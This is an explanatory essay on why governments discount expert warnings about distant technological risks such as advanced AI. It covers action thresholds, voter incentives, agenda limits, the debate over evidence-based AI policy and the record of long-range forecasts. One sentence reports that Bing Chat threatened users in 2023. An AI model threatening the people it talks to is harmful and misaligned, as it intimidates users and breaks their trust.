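# Why policymakers discount expert warnings about distant technological risks, and how incentives to exaggerate make a response harder

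## What a warning asks of a policymaker, and the ways it can be discounted

Scientists and engineers sometimes warn that a technology will do great harm years or decades from now. Physicists did so about nuclear fission, climate scientists about fossil fuels, and many AI researchers now do so about advanced AI. Governments often do little or act late, partly because the warnings concern distant and unfamiliar events, and partly because the experts disagree and may gain money, attention or influence if officials believe them. For policy purposes, a warning is a statement that a specific harm may occur, made to get someone to prevent or reduce it. Officials discount a warning when they give it less weight in a decision than its stated probability and harm call for. This may be a mistake, but it may also be justified, since some people who give warnings are unreliable.

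In *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?*, the forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen (2021) noted that several technology companies were openly saying they meant to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do). Gooen wrote that a company announcing a private nuclear arsenal would draw attention at once, but "with AGI, crickets." Ignorance seemed a poor explanation for the silence, because the dangers had been discussed in books and by famous businessmen for years.

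Gooen had heard three other explanations: the companies were ridiculously overconfident, governments were dramatically incompetent, or AGI would arrive gradually and give no single company a dominant advantage. None quite satisfied Gooen. Many people who had studied the question gave the companies a real chance of success within 10 to 50 years. Governments, particularly in the United States, could quickly start paying attention. Gooen also found it hard to see how anyone could build such a general technology without raising international security concerns. Readers on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, mostly preferred the first explanation and thought AGI was unrealistic.

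One commenter asked what it would look like if the US government did mind. Gooen suggested politicians who talked about AGI in public, intelligence officers at AGI conferences, agency reports on possible scenarios, and early legislation. Another commenter, David Manheim, objected that a government is not one actor. Defense officials who noticed the problem could not respond publicly, while the Federal Trade Commission, which could, was already working on rules for some uses of AI. So part of the silence may have been due to where people were looking. Official attention has grown a great deal since then, and a New York Times piece was even titled *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. But the answers from 2021 are still useful because they offer quite different kinds of explanation.

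### The parts of a warning

A complete warning includes the harm, its probability, its timing, and the action the speaker wants. An official can accept one part and reject another, and the person giving the warning can get one part right and another wrong. Meyer (2016) recounts in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* that the World Health Organization accurately judged the probable spread of swine flu in 2009, but did not recognise and communicate early enough that the virus was no more lethal than ordinary flu, and many countries overreacted. Meyer therefore distinguishes between mistakes about probability, severity, timing, and the size or design of the response.

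Warnings about distant technologies often say too little about what policymakers should do. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter for the UK government's chief scientific adviser, reported a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, of whom 29 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person would exist by 2050, and an 8% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome for humanity, meaning an existential catastrophe. Beckstead and Ord advised against taking these numbers at face value, partly because AI researchers are experts in building systems, not in forecasting their effects on society. The chapter gave policymakers a harm, a probability and a rough date, but it had less to offer on action, suggesting horizon-scanning, foresight programmes and policy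 research.

*Key elements of effective warnings*, from the disaster-reduction site PreventionWeb, recommends that a warning identify who is issuing it, the hazard and its likely impact, the area at risk, what people should do, and when the threat starts and ends. A resident who reads a flood warning like this knows whether to leave the house, but a survey of AI researchers gives a minister no similar guidance on which measures to approve.

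Officials also need a reason to think the problem is theirs to deal with. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, describe warnings as varying mixtures of knowledge claims, relevance claims and action claims. The knowledge claim covers the harm, its probability and its date. An official might accept all of that and still think another ministry or country should respond.

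A warning differs from a forecast because it also calls for action. The philosopher John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, noted that the verb "warn" has two uses. It can tell the hearer that something is the case, as in "I warn you that the bull is about to charge", or tell the hearer to do something, as in "I warn you to stay away from my wife!" A single warning can do both. A forecaster only says what will happen, and has done the job if events bear the forecast out. A policy advocate urges action, whether to prevent a future harm, uphold a principle or make a profit. Jack Davis of the CIA's Sherman Kent Center described the purpose of warning analysis as helping policy officials "prevent or limit damage", which goes beyond prediction. The official therefore has to judge a claim about the world and a request at the same time, from the same person.

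### Four discounts

In *Beyond the Binary*, a study of intelligence warnings, Ikani (2025) notes that a warning may fail because decision-makers are too busy, do not trust the warner, or have political motives for discarding the message. An official who is too busy to read a warning has not discounted it. In the introduction to their book on warnings of war, Meyer, De Franco and Otto likewise distinguish warnings that officials ignore from those they disbelieve and those they do not act on. An official who does consider a warning can discount it on four separate grounds, and the replies to Gooen contain examples of most of them.

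Policymakers can believe a forecast and still discount it because the harm is far off. Haydn Belfield, who worked on AI policy, thought that transformative AI was several decades away and that governments plan badly over such periods. He expected them to pay more attention as it came closer, as they had with nuclear technology and biotechnology. Manheim was more pessimistic. If governments had reliable data that aliens would arrive in ten years, he expected them "to respond by fighting about it and commissioning studies." Electoral incentives also encourage officials to discount distant harms.

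An official who discounts a warning for plausibility doubts the forecast itself, and would doubt it whoever made it. One of Gooen's commenters, who studied computer science and worked in data science, had never met anyone outside the effective altruism movement who seriously believed that superintelligent computers could take over the world within decades. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written that people with alarming views of AI often fail to see "how completely crazy they sound" to a senior policymaker who is already dealing with a land war in Europe and a possible surge in prices. Another commenter compared AGI to colonising Mars and replacing state currencies with cryptocurrency, other grand corporate plans that governments had not treated as imminent. Someone pointed out in reply that governments do act on the parts they find believable, such as tax evasion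 with cryptocurrency.

Officials may also discount a warning because of its source, even if they would believe the same claim from someone else. Gooen assumed that governments heard talk of AGI as "overconfident marketing-speak". When OpenAI's leaders called for regulation of the most capable systems in 2023, Bryson (2023), in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, took them to be asking governments to help the company and its backers protect their market position. Officials may also distrust a source because it has been wrong before. The United States repeatedly warned its allies before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but Paris and Berlin remained unconvinced, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. Ikani attributes much of their doubt to the memory of the American intelligence failure over Iraq.

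Finally, an official may discount a warning because the proposed remedy looks ineffective or too expensive, or because they simply dislike it. Dislike of the remedy can turn into disbelief in the problem. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this in four studies in *Solution Aversion*. In one, participants read about climate change and either regulatory restrictions or profit from green technology as a solution, then said whether they agreed with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Among Republicans, 17% agreed when the solution was regulation and 64% when it was green technology, according to the Bangor Daily News in *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014). About 80% of Democrats agreed in both conditions. The effect is not confined to the right, since supporters of gun control showed the same kind of scepticism in a study about crime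 when they disliked the implied solution. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell told Duke Today in *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014). The gap of 47 percentage points among Republicans is large, but the participants were members of the public, and officials with staff and briefings might behave differently.

The same grounds for discounting a warning appear in work on past disasters. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, two former US national security officials, drew up a "Cassandra coefficient" of 24 factors for recognising warnings that people wrongly dismiss. NDU Press (2017) lists among them that the event has never happened before, which affects the warning's plausibility, and that the predictor has an off-putting personality, which affects how people judge the source. The Washington Times (2017) mentions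 "ideological response rejection", which means discounting a warning because of the remedy it calls for.

In practice, the four ways of discounting a warning are hard to tell apart, since an official can express any of them by saying "I am not convinced." A test can separate them by changing one element of the warning, such as the date, the evidence, the speaker or the proposed measure, and keeping the rest constant. Campbell and Kay changed the measure. People who issue warnings can rarely run such a test on a minister. They tend to assume that the minister doubts the risk, so they reply with more evidence of it.

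### The action threshold

Some arithmetic shows how the discounts combine. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the loss if it happens, *C* the cost of a precaution, and *e* the share of the loss that the precaution averts. Without the precaution the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the government pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. The precaution is worth taking if

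*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*eL*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which the precaution is worth its cost. For measures that prevent the whole loss, forecasters of natural hazards use a simpler version, the cost-loss ratio *C*/*L*. Stephenson (2025) uses it to study warnings of extreme events. If $4,000 of overtime for road crews would prevent $1 million of losses in a snowstorm, the crews should go out whenever the chance of a storm is above 0.4%.

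Suppose a measure costs $2 billion and would avert 20% of a $1 trillion loss. The threshold is 2/(0.2 × 1,000), or 1%. An expert puts the probability of the loss at 10%. An official who thinks experts overstate such probabilities fivefold would lower that to 2%, which is still twice the threshold, and should act. But if the official also thinks the measure would avert only 5% of the loss, the threshold rises to 4%, which is above the official's 2% estimate.

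| What the official thinks | Probability heard | Share of loss averted | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert is right and the measure works as described | 10% | 20% | 1% | Act |
| The expert overstates fivefold | 2% | 20% | 1% | Act |
| The measure is weak | 10% | 5% | 4% | Act |
| The expert overstates and the measure is weak | 2% | 5% | 4% | Do not act |

Neither doubt alone would lead the official to reject the measure. It costs $2 billion and averts an expected loss of $20 billion, so its cost exceeds its benefit only if the official discounts the benefit by a factor of more than ten. The two doubts together discount it by a factor of twenty. The expert will think the official doesn't believe in the risk, but the official would have accepted the measure without the doubt about the remedy. More evidence about the risk would change the decision only if it doubled the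 probability that the official hears. Alternatively, the expert could show that the measure averts a little over 10% of the loss, which would be enough even if the official still thought that experts exaggerate.

The discounts change different terms in the formula. Doubts about plausibility and about the source both lower *p*. A discount for time shrinks *L*. At 3% a year, a $1 trillion loss twenty years away counts as about $554 billion today, which raises the original threshold from 1% to 1.8%. The official who hears 2% should still act, but only by a small margin. Doubt about the remedy lowers *e* or raises *C*. (The people in Campbell and Kay's experiment, less defensibly, let their view of the remedy change their *p*.) A cheap measure isn't necessarily worthwhile. Without the time discount, a $20 million programme that averted 0.1% of the same loss would have a threshold of 2%, twice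 that of the $2 billion measure.

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, applied this reasoning to three American defences against a repeat of the attacks of 11 September 2001. A secondary barrier, which protects the cockpit while its door is open in flight, would cost $13.5 million a year across the US fleet and pays for itself if the chance of an attack that would otherwise succeed exceeds 0.5% a year. A programme that arms pilots pays for itself if that chance exceeds 2%. Federal air marshals cost $1.2 billion a year and would be worth it only if there were more than two such attacks every year. Someone who put the chance of an attack at an alarming 10% a year should therefore want the barriers and the armed pilots but oppose the marshals, and it would be a mistake to take that opposition for complacency about terrorism.

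The formula has no term for a precaution's side effects, but they can be added to *C* if they are known. In the example, $8 billion of side effects would raise the threshold from 1% to 5%. A precaution can also make the harm itself more likely. Israeli leaders were warned before the Yom Kippur War of 1973 but hesitated to mobilise, Ikani writes, because mobilisation would have hurt the economy and might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. Effectiveness also doesn't always rise in proportion to spending. Meyer points out that flood protection and vaccination programmes need a minimum scale to work at all, so a half-measure can be worse value than either a full programme or none.

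Irreversibility is a harder problem. The road authority faces the same decision every winter, so a rule based on averages will serve it well over many storms, and it can correct its estimates as it goes. Stewart and Mueller note that governments usually take this kind of risk-neutral approach, since they can absorb losses that would ruin a household. Averages are a poorer guide to a catastrophe that would leave no later decisions to make, and Beckstead and Ord argue that governments cannot learn to manage existential risks by trial and error. This favours acting on less evidence than usual. But remedies can be irreversible too. In a case study within the same chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh consider cooling the planet with sulphate particles in the upper atmosphere, which might cause catastrophic warming if stopped suddenly. They add that doing nothing is also a decision once such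 a technology is available.

The formula also treats costs and losses as if they fell on one person. In Beckstead and Ord's account, regulators and the regulated industries would bear most of the cost of regulating a dangerous technology, while the benefits would be spread thinly and hard to see. Many of those benefits would go to future generations, whose interests are hard to represent in political decisions. A precaution can therefore meet the formula's threshold for a country as a whole and still leave the people who have to approve it worse off.

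## Distance in time: elections, scarce attention and the case for waiting

A minister who approves a precaution against a harm twenty years away has to pay for it now and will probably have left office before anyone can tell whether it worked, which makes delay tempting. Neglecting distant risks because voters reward other things, or because nobody in government has time for them, is a failure. But a government that waits will usually know more when it acts, and sometimes that is worth the delay.

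### What people in policy work report

*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. The interviews took place from late 2019 into 2020, and each lasted 30 to 80 minutes. The questions covered dangers over the next 50 to 100 years, how well current arrangements would cope, and what stood in the way of better ones. Nathan and Hyams labelled passages in the transcripts and gradually grouped the labels into four themes: scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside government.

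The scepticism was about existing institutions rather than the risks. A UN policy lead on health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Several people thought governments change only after a disaster. In late 2019 a senior government adviser recalled that the United States had rethought threats to its security only after 11 September 2001, and feared the world would treat pandemics the same way.

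In their realist explanations, the interviewees attributed neglect to incentives. The same adviser said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding from year to year. An intergovernmental civil servant said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization respond to member states, the 24-hour news cycle and rival agencies, and have little incentive to look at risk. But when Nathan and Hyams pressed them, interviewees resisted the idea that power and incentives explain everything. One, who had left a government research role for civil society, blamed much of the short-termism on limited "bandwidth" and compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs".

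The third theme was more hopeful. Interviewees thought that individuals could make a difference, often through their choice of words. An adviser to legislators had persuaded a congressional staffer to make a small change to the language of a directive, which resulted in significant funding for ethics research, although the member of Congress had no interest in the subject. But one interviewee thought that talk of "global catastrophic risk" scares senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. The former government researcher hoped to be able, within three to five years, to tell a four-star general about working on existential risk "and not be looked at like I'm a doomsday prepper". People who fear being seen that way have a reason to keep quiet about a risk they believe in. Under the fourth theme, perhaps unsurprisingly, several interviewees placed more hope in scientists,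 companies and funders than in governments.

Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these views are, and Nathan and Hyams do not claim that they can. They started with trusted contacts and found others through them, so the interviewees may take catastrophic risk more seriously than most of their colleagues. Some of the most telling remarks come from the same few people. For example, the interviewee who complained about bandwidth also feared looking like a doomsday prepper, and had already left government. The interviews are good evidence that these pressures exist, but they are a weak basis for judging how much each one matters.

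### What voters reward

The electoral incentive is easier to measure. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for disasters. For almost every US county, they combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with data on disaster damage and on federal spending in the three years before each election. The spending covered relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican would not distort the result.

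An increase in disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote for the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of spending saved about $49.4 million in that cycle, or about $7.37 per dollar. The savings continue in later cycles but shrink as the defences wear out. Assuming depreciation of 6% a year and interest of 4%, they add up to about $15 per dollar. The margin of error for the first cycle is wide, from about $1.60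 to $13 per dollar, though even the low end exceeds the amount spent. The next dollar may also save less than the average one if agencies fund the most urgent projects first.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals. Collective relief, such as clearing debris, won no votes. Nearly all preparedness spending is collective, and nobody can identify the floods that a levee prevented. Although Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, their tests do not point to impatience. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief over three years, and voters ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term.

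Voters may reward preparedness more when it is visible. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in the Democrats' share of the vote was 1.9 points more favourable to them in participating counties than elsewhere, although other differences between the counties could explain this. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck one of the areas it had helped to prepare.

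Politicians may also misread voters. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, legislators typically assume that the public cares more about relief after a disaster than about preparing for one, when it cares about both equally. This is consistent with the election results, since people can favour preparedness without voting on it. But a politician who underestimates support for preparedness will underspend on it even where voters would have accepted the spending.

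### Impatience or doubt about delivery

The difference between spending one year before an election and spending three years before it is small, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) note in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*. They tested a much larger difference in timing in a survey experiment, run in two waves in 2008. American respondents read about a reform of Social Security, the state pension scheme, that would make small tax rises and benefit cuts now to avoid larger ones later. Some read that the crisis would otherwise come in five years, and others in 40 years. Support was nearly 20% higher in the five-year version, Jacobs and Matthews (2013) report in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*.

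The researchers found that people doubted the benefits would arrive at all. Projections over 40 years can easily go wrong, and later politicians can spend the money on something else. There was little sign that people put a low value on the future or expected to die before the benefits arrived. When the researchers reassured some respondents that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping", the effect of delay shrank, and delay mattered only to people with little trust in government.

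The finding about trust depends heavily on one survey question. *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008), a draft based on the 1,067 people in the first wave, used three questions about trust, and only the one about whether the government wastes tax money gave the expected result. The effect was clearest when respondents said whether they would personally pay for the reform. Among the least trusting people who had received no reassurance, moving the benefits from 40 years away to five raised willingness to pay by 18.4 points on a 100-point scale. Among the more trusting, it made no detectable difference. Only 19 people in the more trusting group thought the government wasted very little, and the rest thought it wasted some. The result may not hold everywhere, since trust made no such difference in Finland.

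The evidence against pure selfishness is firmer. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people in the UK to choose between pairs of hypothetical life-saving policies. They preferred earlier benefits, but showed no special preference for benefits within their own lifetimes. They also gave more weight to the number of lives saved than to the date, choosing to save many lives later over a few sooner. Attitudes to the future also have some influence. Marginal Revolution's *Time Preference, Parenthood and Policy Preferences* (2024) describes research by Alex Gazmararian, who found in a small sample that support for climate policy rises after people have children.

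Doubt about delivery can be reasonable. If each four-year term brings a 10% chance that a new government will drop a programme, the programme has a 59% chance of lasting twenty years. A voter who is not impatient would then value its benefits about as little as someone who discounts the future at 3% a year. A better guarantee might persuade this voter, but saying that future generations matter will not help. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment if the law reserved the revenue for that purpose in a trust fund. They were also more willing to pay fuel taxes for projects overseen by their local government than for projects overseen by Congress. Jacobs (2016), in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*, notes that democratic governments differ substantially in their willingness to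 invest in the long term.

### Limited agenda space

Many distant risks never lead to a proposal that voters could reject. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner trace much of this neglect to scarce attention. A government can divide routine work among agencies and committees, which deal with thousands of matters at once. But a major policy change usually needs the attention of presidents, ministers or party leaders, who can take up only a few problems at a time.

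An issue that misses this short list gets almost no attention, however important it is. If a cabinet can take on five large problems a year and a distant risk always ranks eighth, the risk will get no attention in any year, even if every minister agrees that it is the country's eighth most important problem. Jones and Baumgartner found a matching pattern in budgets. Most programmes change very little from one year to the next, a few change enormously, and moderate changes are rarer than one would expect if governments responded steadily to new information.

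So officials' silence is weak evidence of what they believe. Wars and recessions do need leaders' time, so a short list is reasonable, but ranking problems by urgency alone is harder to defend. A distant risk then rises up the list only as the time for cheap prevention runs out, unless a focusing event (a sudden, visible incident) pushes it up sooner. One way round this is to give the risk to a body that will work on it every year without the cabinet's attention. The UN health security official in Nathan and Hyams said, roughly, that the International Health Regulations, the global rules on reporting outbreaks, have survived because people focus on what is in front of them, and an area with staff and money continues to have somebody focused on it.

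### The case for waiting

A government may also wait on purpose. In the earlier example, a measure costs $2 billion and would avert 20% of a $1 trillion loss. If there is a 2% chance that the danger is real, acting now averts an expected loss of $4 billion, for a net gain of $2 billion. If the government instead waits for research to settle whether the danger is real, and pays only if it is, the expected cost falls to $40 million. The expected net gain then nearly doubles to $3.96 billion, provided the measure still works as well after the delay.

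But delay may make the measure less effective. If it averts only 10% of the loss by the time the research is done, the gain from waiting is $1.96 billion, slightly less than the gain from acting at once. With a 2% chance of danger, waiting is better as long as the measure keeps a little more than half its effect. With a 10% chance, it would have to keep about 91%. The case for waiting is strongest for dangers that are probably not real and that a government could still deal with late. It also assumes that the research will give a clear answer before the harm occurs.

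Early measures can also miss their target, as the response to swine flu did in 2009. Some proposals for AI regulation apply to any system whose development uses more than a set amount of money or computing power. Even people who defend these thresholds accept that spending and computing power can be poor measures of danger, so such rules may burden harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

But control tends to get harder with time. David Collingridge described this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course cheaply but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which met when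 cars were still easy to control but thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

The Collingridge dilemma is often cited as an argument for acting early, but it is just as much a warning that early action is taken before a technology's effects are known. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct and continuing to look for signs that they need correcting. A government can also agree now on rules that take effect only if a stated condition is met.

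### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The same dilemma divides researchers on AI policy. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using numerical estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. But they add that governments do not worry much about alien invasions, for example, because they have to set priorities.

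An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no similar past events for extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have a physical theory and thousands of small impacts to extrapolate from. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither, so they rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median forecasting specialist gave 0.38%.

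Narayanan and Kapoor show why a better record on other questions is not a good reason to trust a forecaster about rare events. If one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, the second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But the two would differ on only about one forecast in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point, so luck would affect their scores far more than this difference would. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

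Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such forecasts, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They favour policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Aryeh Englander, a reader of AI Snake Oil, objected that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restrictions would probably increase it. They answer such objections by saying that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it does not follow from the weakness of the forecasts.

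When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he wrote that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that evidence is indispensable, but argues that setting too high a standard for it can keep it from appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons not to share it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise firms that written records of a danger can lose them a lawsuit. A government that waits may therefore learn little. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

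Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process regulation governs how they do it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 goals, including registration of advanced systems, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they counted nine as fully in place in the European Union. The UK and the United States each had one, a government institute for AI safety or security.

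Critics might say that such rules are burdensome or will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this, and that if the information persuades lawmakers to go further, evidence will have guided policy as it should. The point about existing promises is stronger for registration than for independent assessments, which cost more. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's long campaign of delay. The comparison shows that people can use such calls to stall, but doesn't establish who is stalling now.

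Each side is right about a different kind of measure. Suppose the tournament's forecasts referred to the $1 trillion loss in the earlier example. The $2 billion measure was worthwhile only if the probability of that loss was above 1%, so the AI experts' median of 3% supports it and the forecasting specialists' 0.38% does not. There is no good way to choose between the two forecasts, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the numbers cannot settle the matter. A reporting rule that cost $20 million and averted 1% of the loss would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.2%. Both medians are higher than that, so Casper and colleagues have the better case for acting now. Such a rule might even meet Narayanan and Kapoor's own condition, if the reports were useful for more ordinary problems with AI.

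The decision is difficult when a measure is expensive and the harm may give no clear sign before it happens. Reporting rules might reveal nothing in time, and a government that insists on evidence before acting is betting that some will appear while the measure can still work. Neither side offers a way to judge that bet without at least a rough estimate of the probability.

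## Why forecasts of great change sound absurd to non-specialists

An official who needs a rough probability but cannot follow the science can still reason that most predictions of drastic technological change have failed, so the forecast that AI will transform or endanger the world will probably fail too. People reason the same way, quite sensibly, when they ignore an advertisement for a miracle cure without reading the clinical trials.

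Scholars also cite past forecasts that have not come true as a reason for doubt. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years without such an explosion should make people more sceptical of forecasts that AI will soon destroy humanity. But past forecasts have a more mixed record than this argument assumes, and it is not obvious which of them are fair comparisons for AI.

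### How often long-range forecasts come true

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% were rated accurate, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation for months at a time and mining with nuclear explosives. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the confident estimates behind the list, which Muehlhauser sees as extreme overconfidence.

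Other reviews have produced very different figures. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and had ten senior US Army scientists judge them. They also cite a study of mental health forecasts and a broad review of technology forecasts by Fye and colleagues (2013). In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked Americans' predictions from those fifty years.

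| Forecasts | Judged accurate | Test of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations, predicted in 1967 for 2000 | About 45% | The panel's average rating was "okay" or better |
| 81 military technologies, predicted in the 1990s for 2020 | 76% | A tested system existed somewhere, with partial credit |
| 18 predictions about mental health care, made in 1981 for 2011 | 72% | The predicted development did or did not occur |
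| Technology forecasts 11 or more years ahead | 14% | The event happened close to the predicted year |
| American predictions made between 1890 and 1940 | Under half | The prediction had come true or was coming true |

The results depend heavily on the test. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would pass if the event happened between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti required only a working system in some country, even if no army had bought it. They left out vague statements and treated predictions hedged with "if research succeeds" as unconditional. Kott and Perconti both held senior posts at the US Army's research laboratory, which has some stake in long-range forecasts being useful.

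Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for better evidence and concluded that the historical record teaches very little. Many forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate "reliable" meant. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and often nobody had planned to check the results. There is also usually no baseline. A forecaster can get everything right by predicting only easy things, so unless we know what an ordinary well-informed person would have said in 1967, we can't easily tell whether 45% is a good score.

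These figures leave out the technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a much more serious limitation of their study than the difficulty of grading forecasts. The omission also matters for sceptics, who are themselves forecasting that things will stay roughly as they are. Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of a continuing status quo and predictions of change.

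Even if most forecasts of drastic change fail, an official may still need to act on one. In the earlier example, the $2 billion measure was worthwhile if the probability of the harm was above 1%. The lowest success rate in the table is 14%. These rates come mostly from ordinary inventions, so they aren't estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, but they show that a forecast that will "probably" fail can still have a chance of success well above 1%.

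### What to compare a forecast with

The argument also assumes that a forecast about AI should be compared with past forecasts that failed. Any forecast fits into many comparison classes, or groups of past cases, whose success rates can differ widely. A forecast of transformative AI is both a prediction of drastic change and a forecast about computing. Albright found that the 1967 forecasts about computers and communications were about 80% correct, while those in every other field were below about 50%. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with an average accuracy of 0.87 for technologies that gather and process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. Albright suggests that the computing forecasts did better because computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

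A question about mathematics shows how much the choice matters. In August and September 2025, the AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000.

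Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the prizes' first 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution within five years is about 18%. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster Dan Mayland points out that the problems are much older than the prizes, with an average age of roughly 100 years. At one solution in 700 problem-years, the chance of solving at least one of the remaining six within five years is only about 4%. Neither estimate accounts for AI, and someone who considered AI's recent results in mathematics competitions might give a much higher one.

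The median expert forecast in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) for a Millennium Prize Problem being solved with AI was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many of those with low forecasts pointed out that only one of the problems had been solved in 25 years. One expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. Those with high forecasts mostly ignored the historical rate or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. They often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said that a solution might be a year or a year and a half away.

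In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The low forecasts for 2027 will still score well, because the forecasting question counts a solution only after the Clay Institute has accepted it, at least two years after publication. People who relied on the history of the problems were right about the institute's rules, but they didn't expect a solution so soon.

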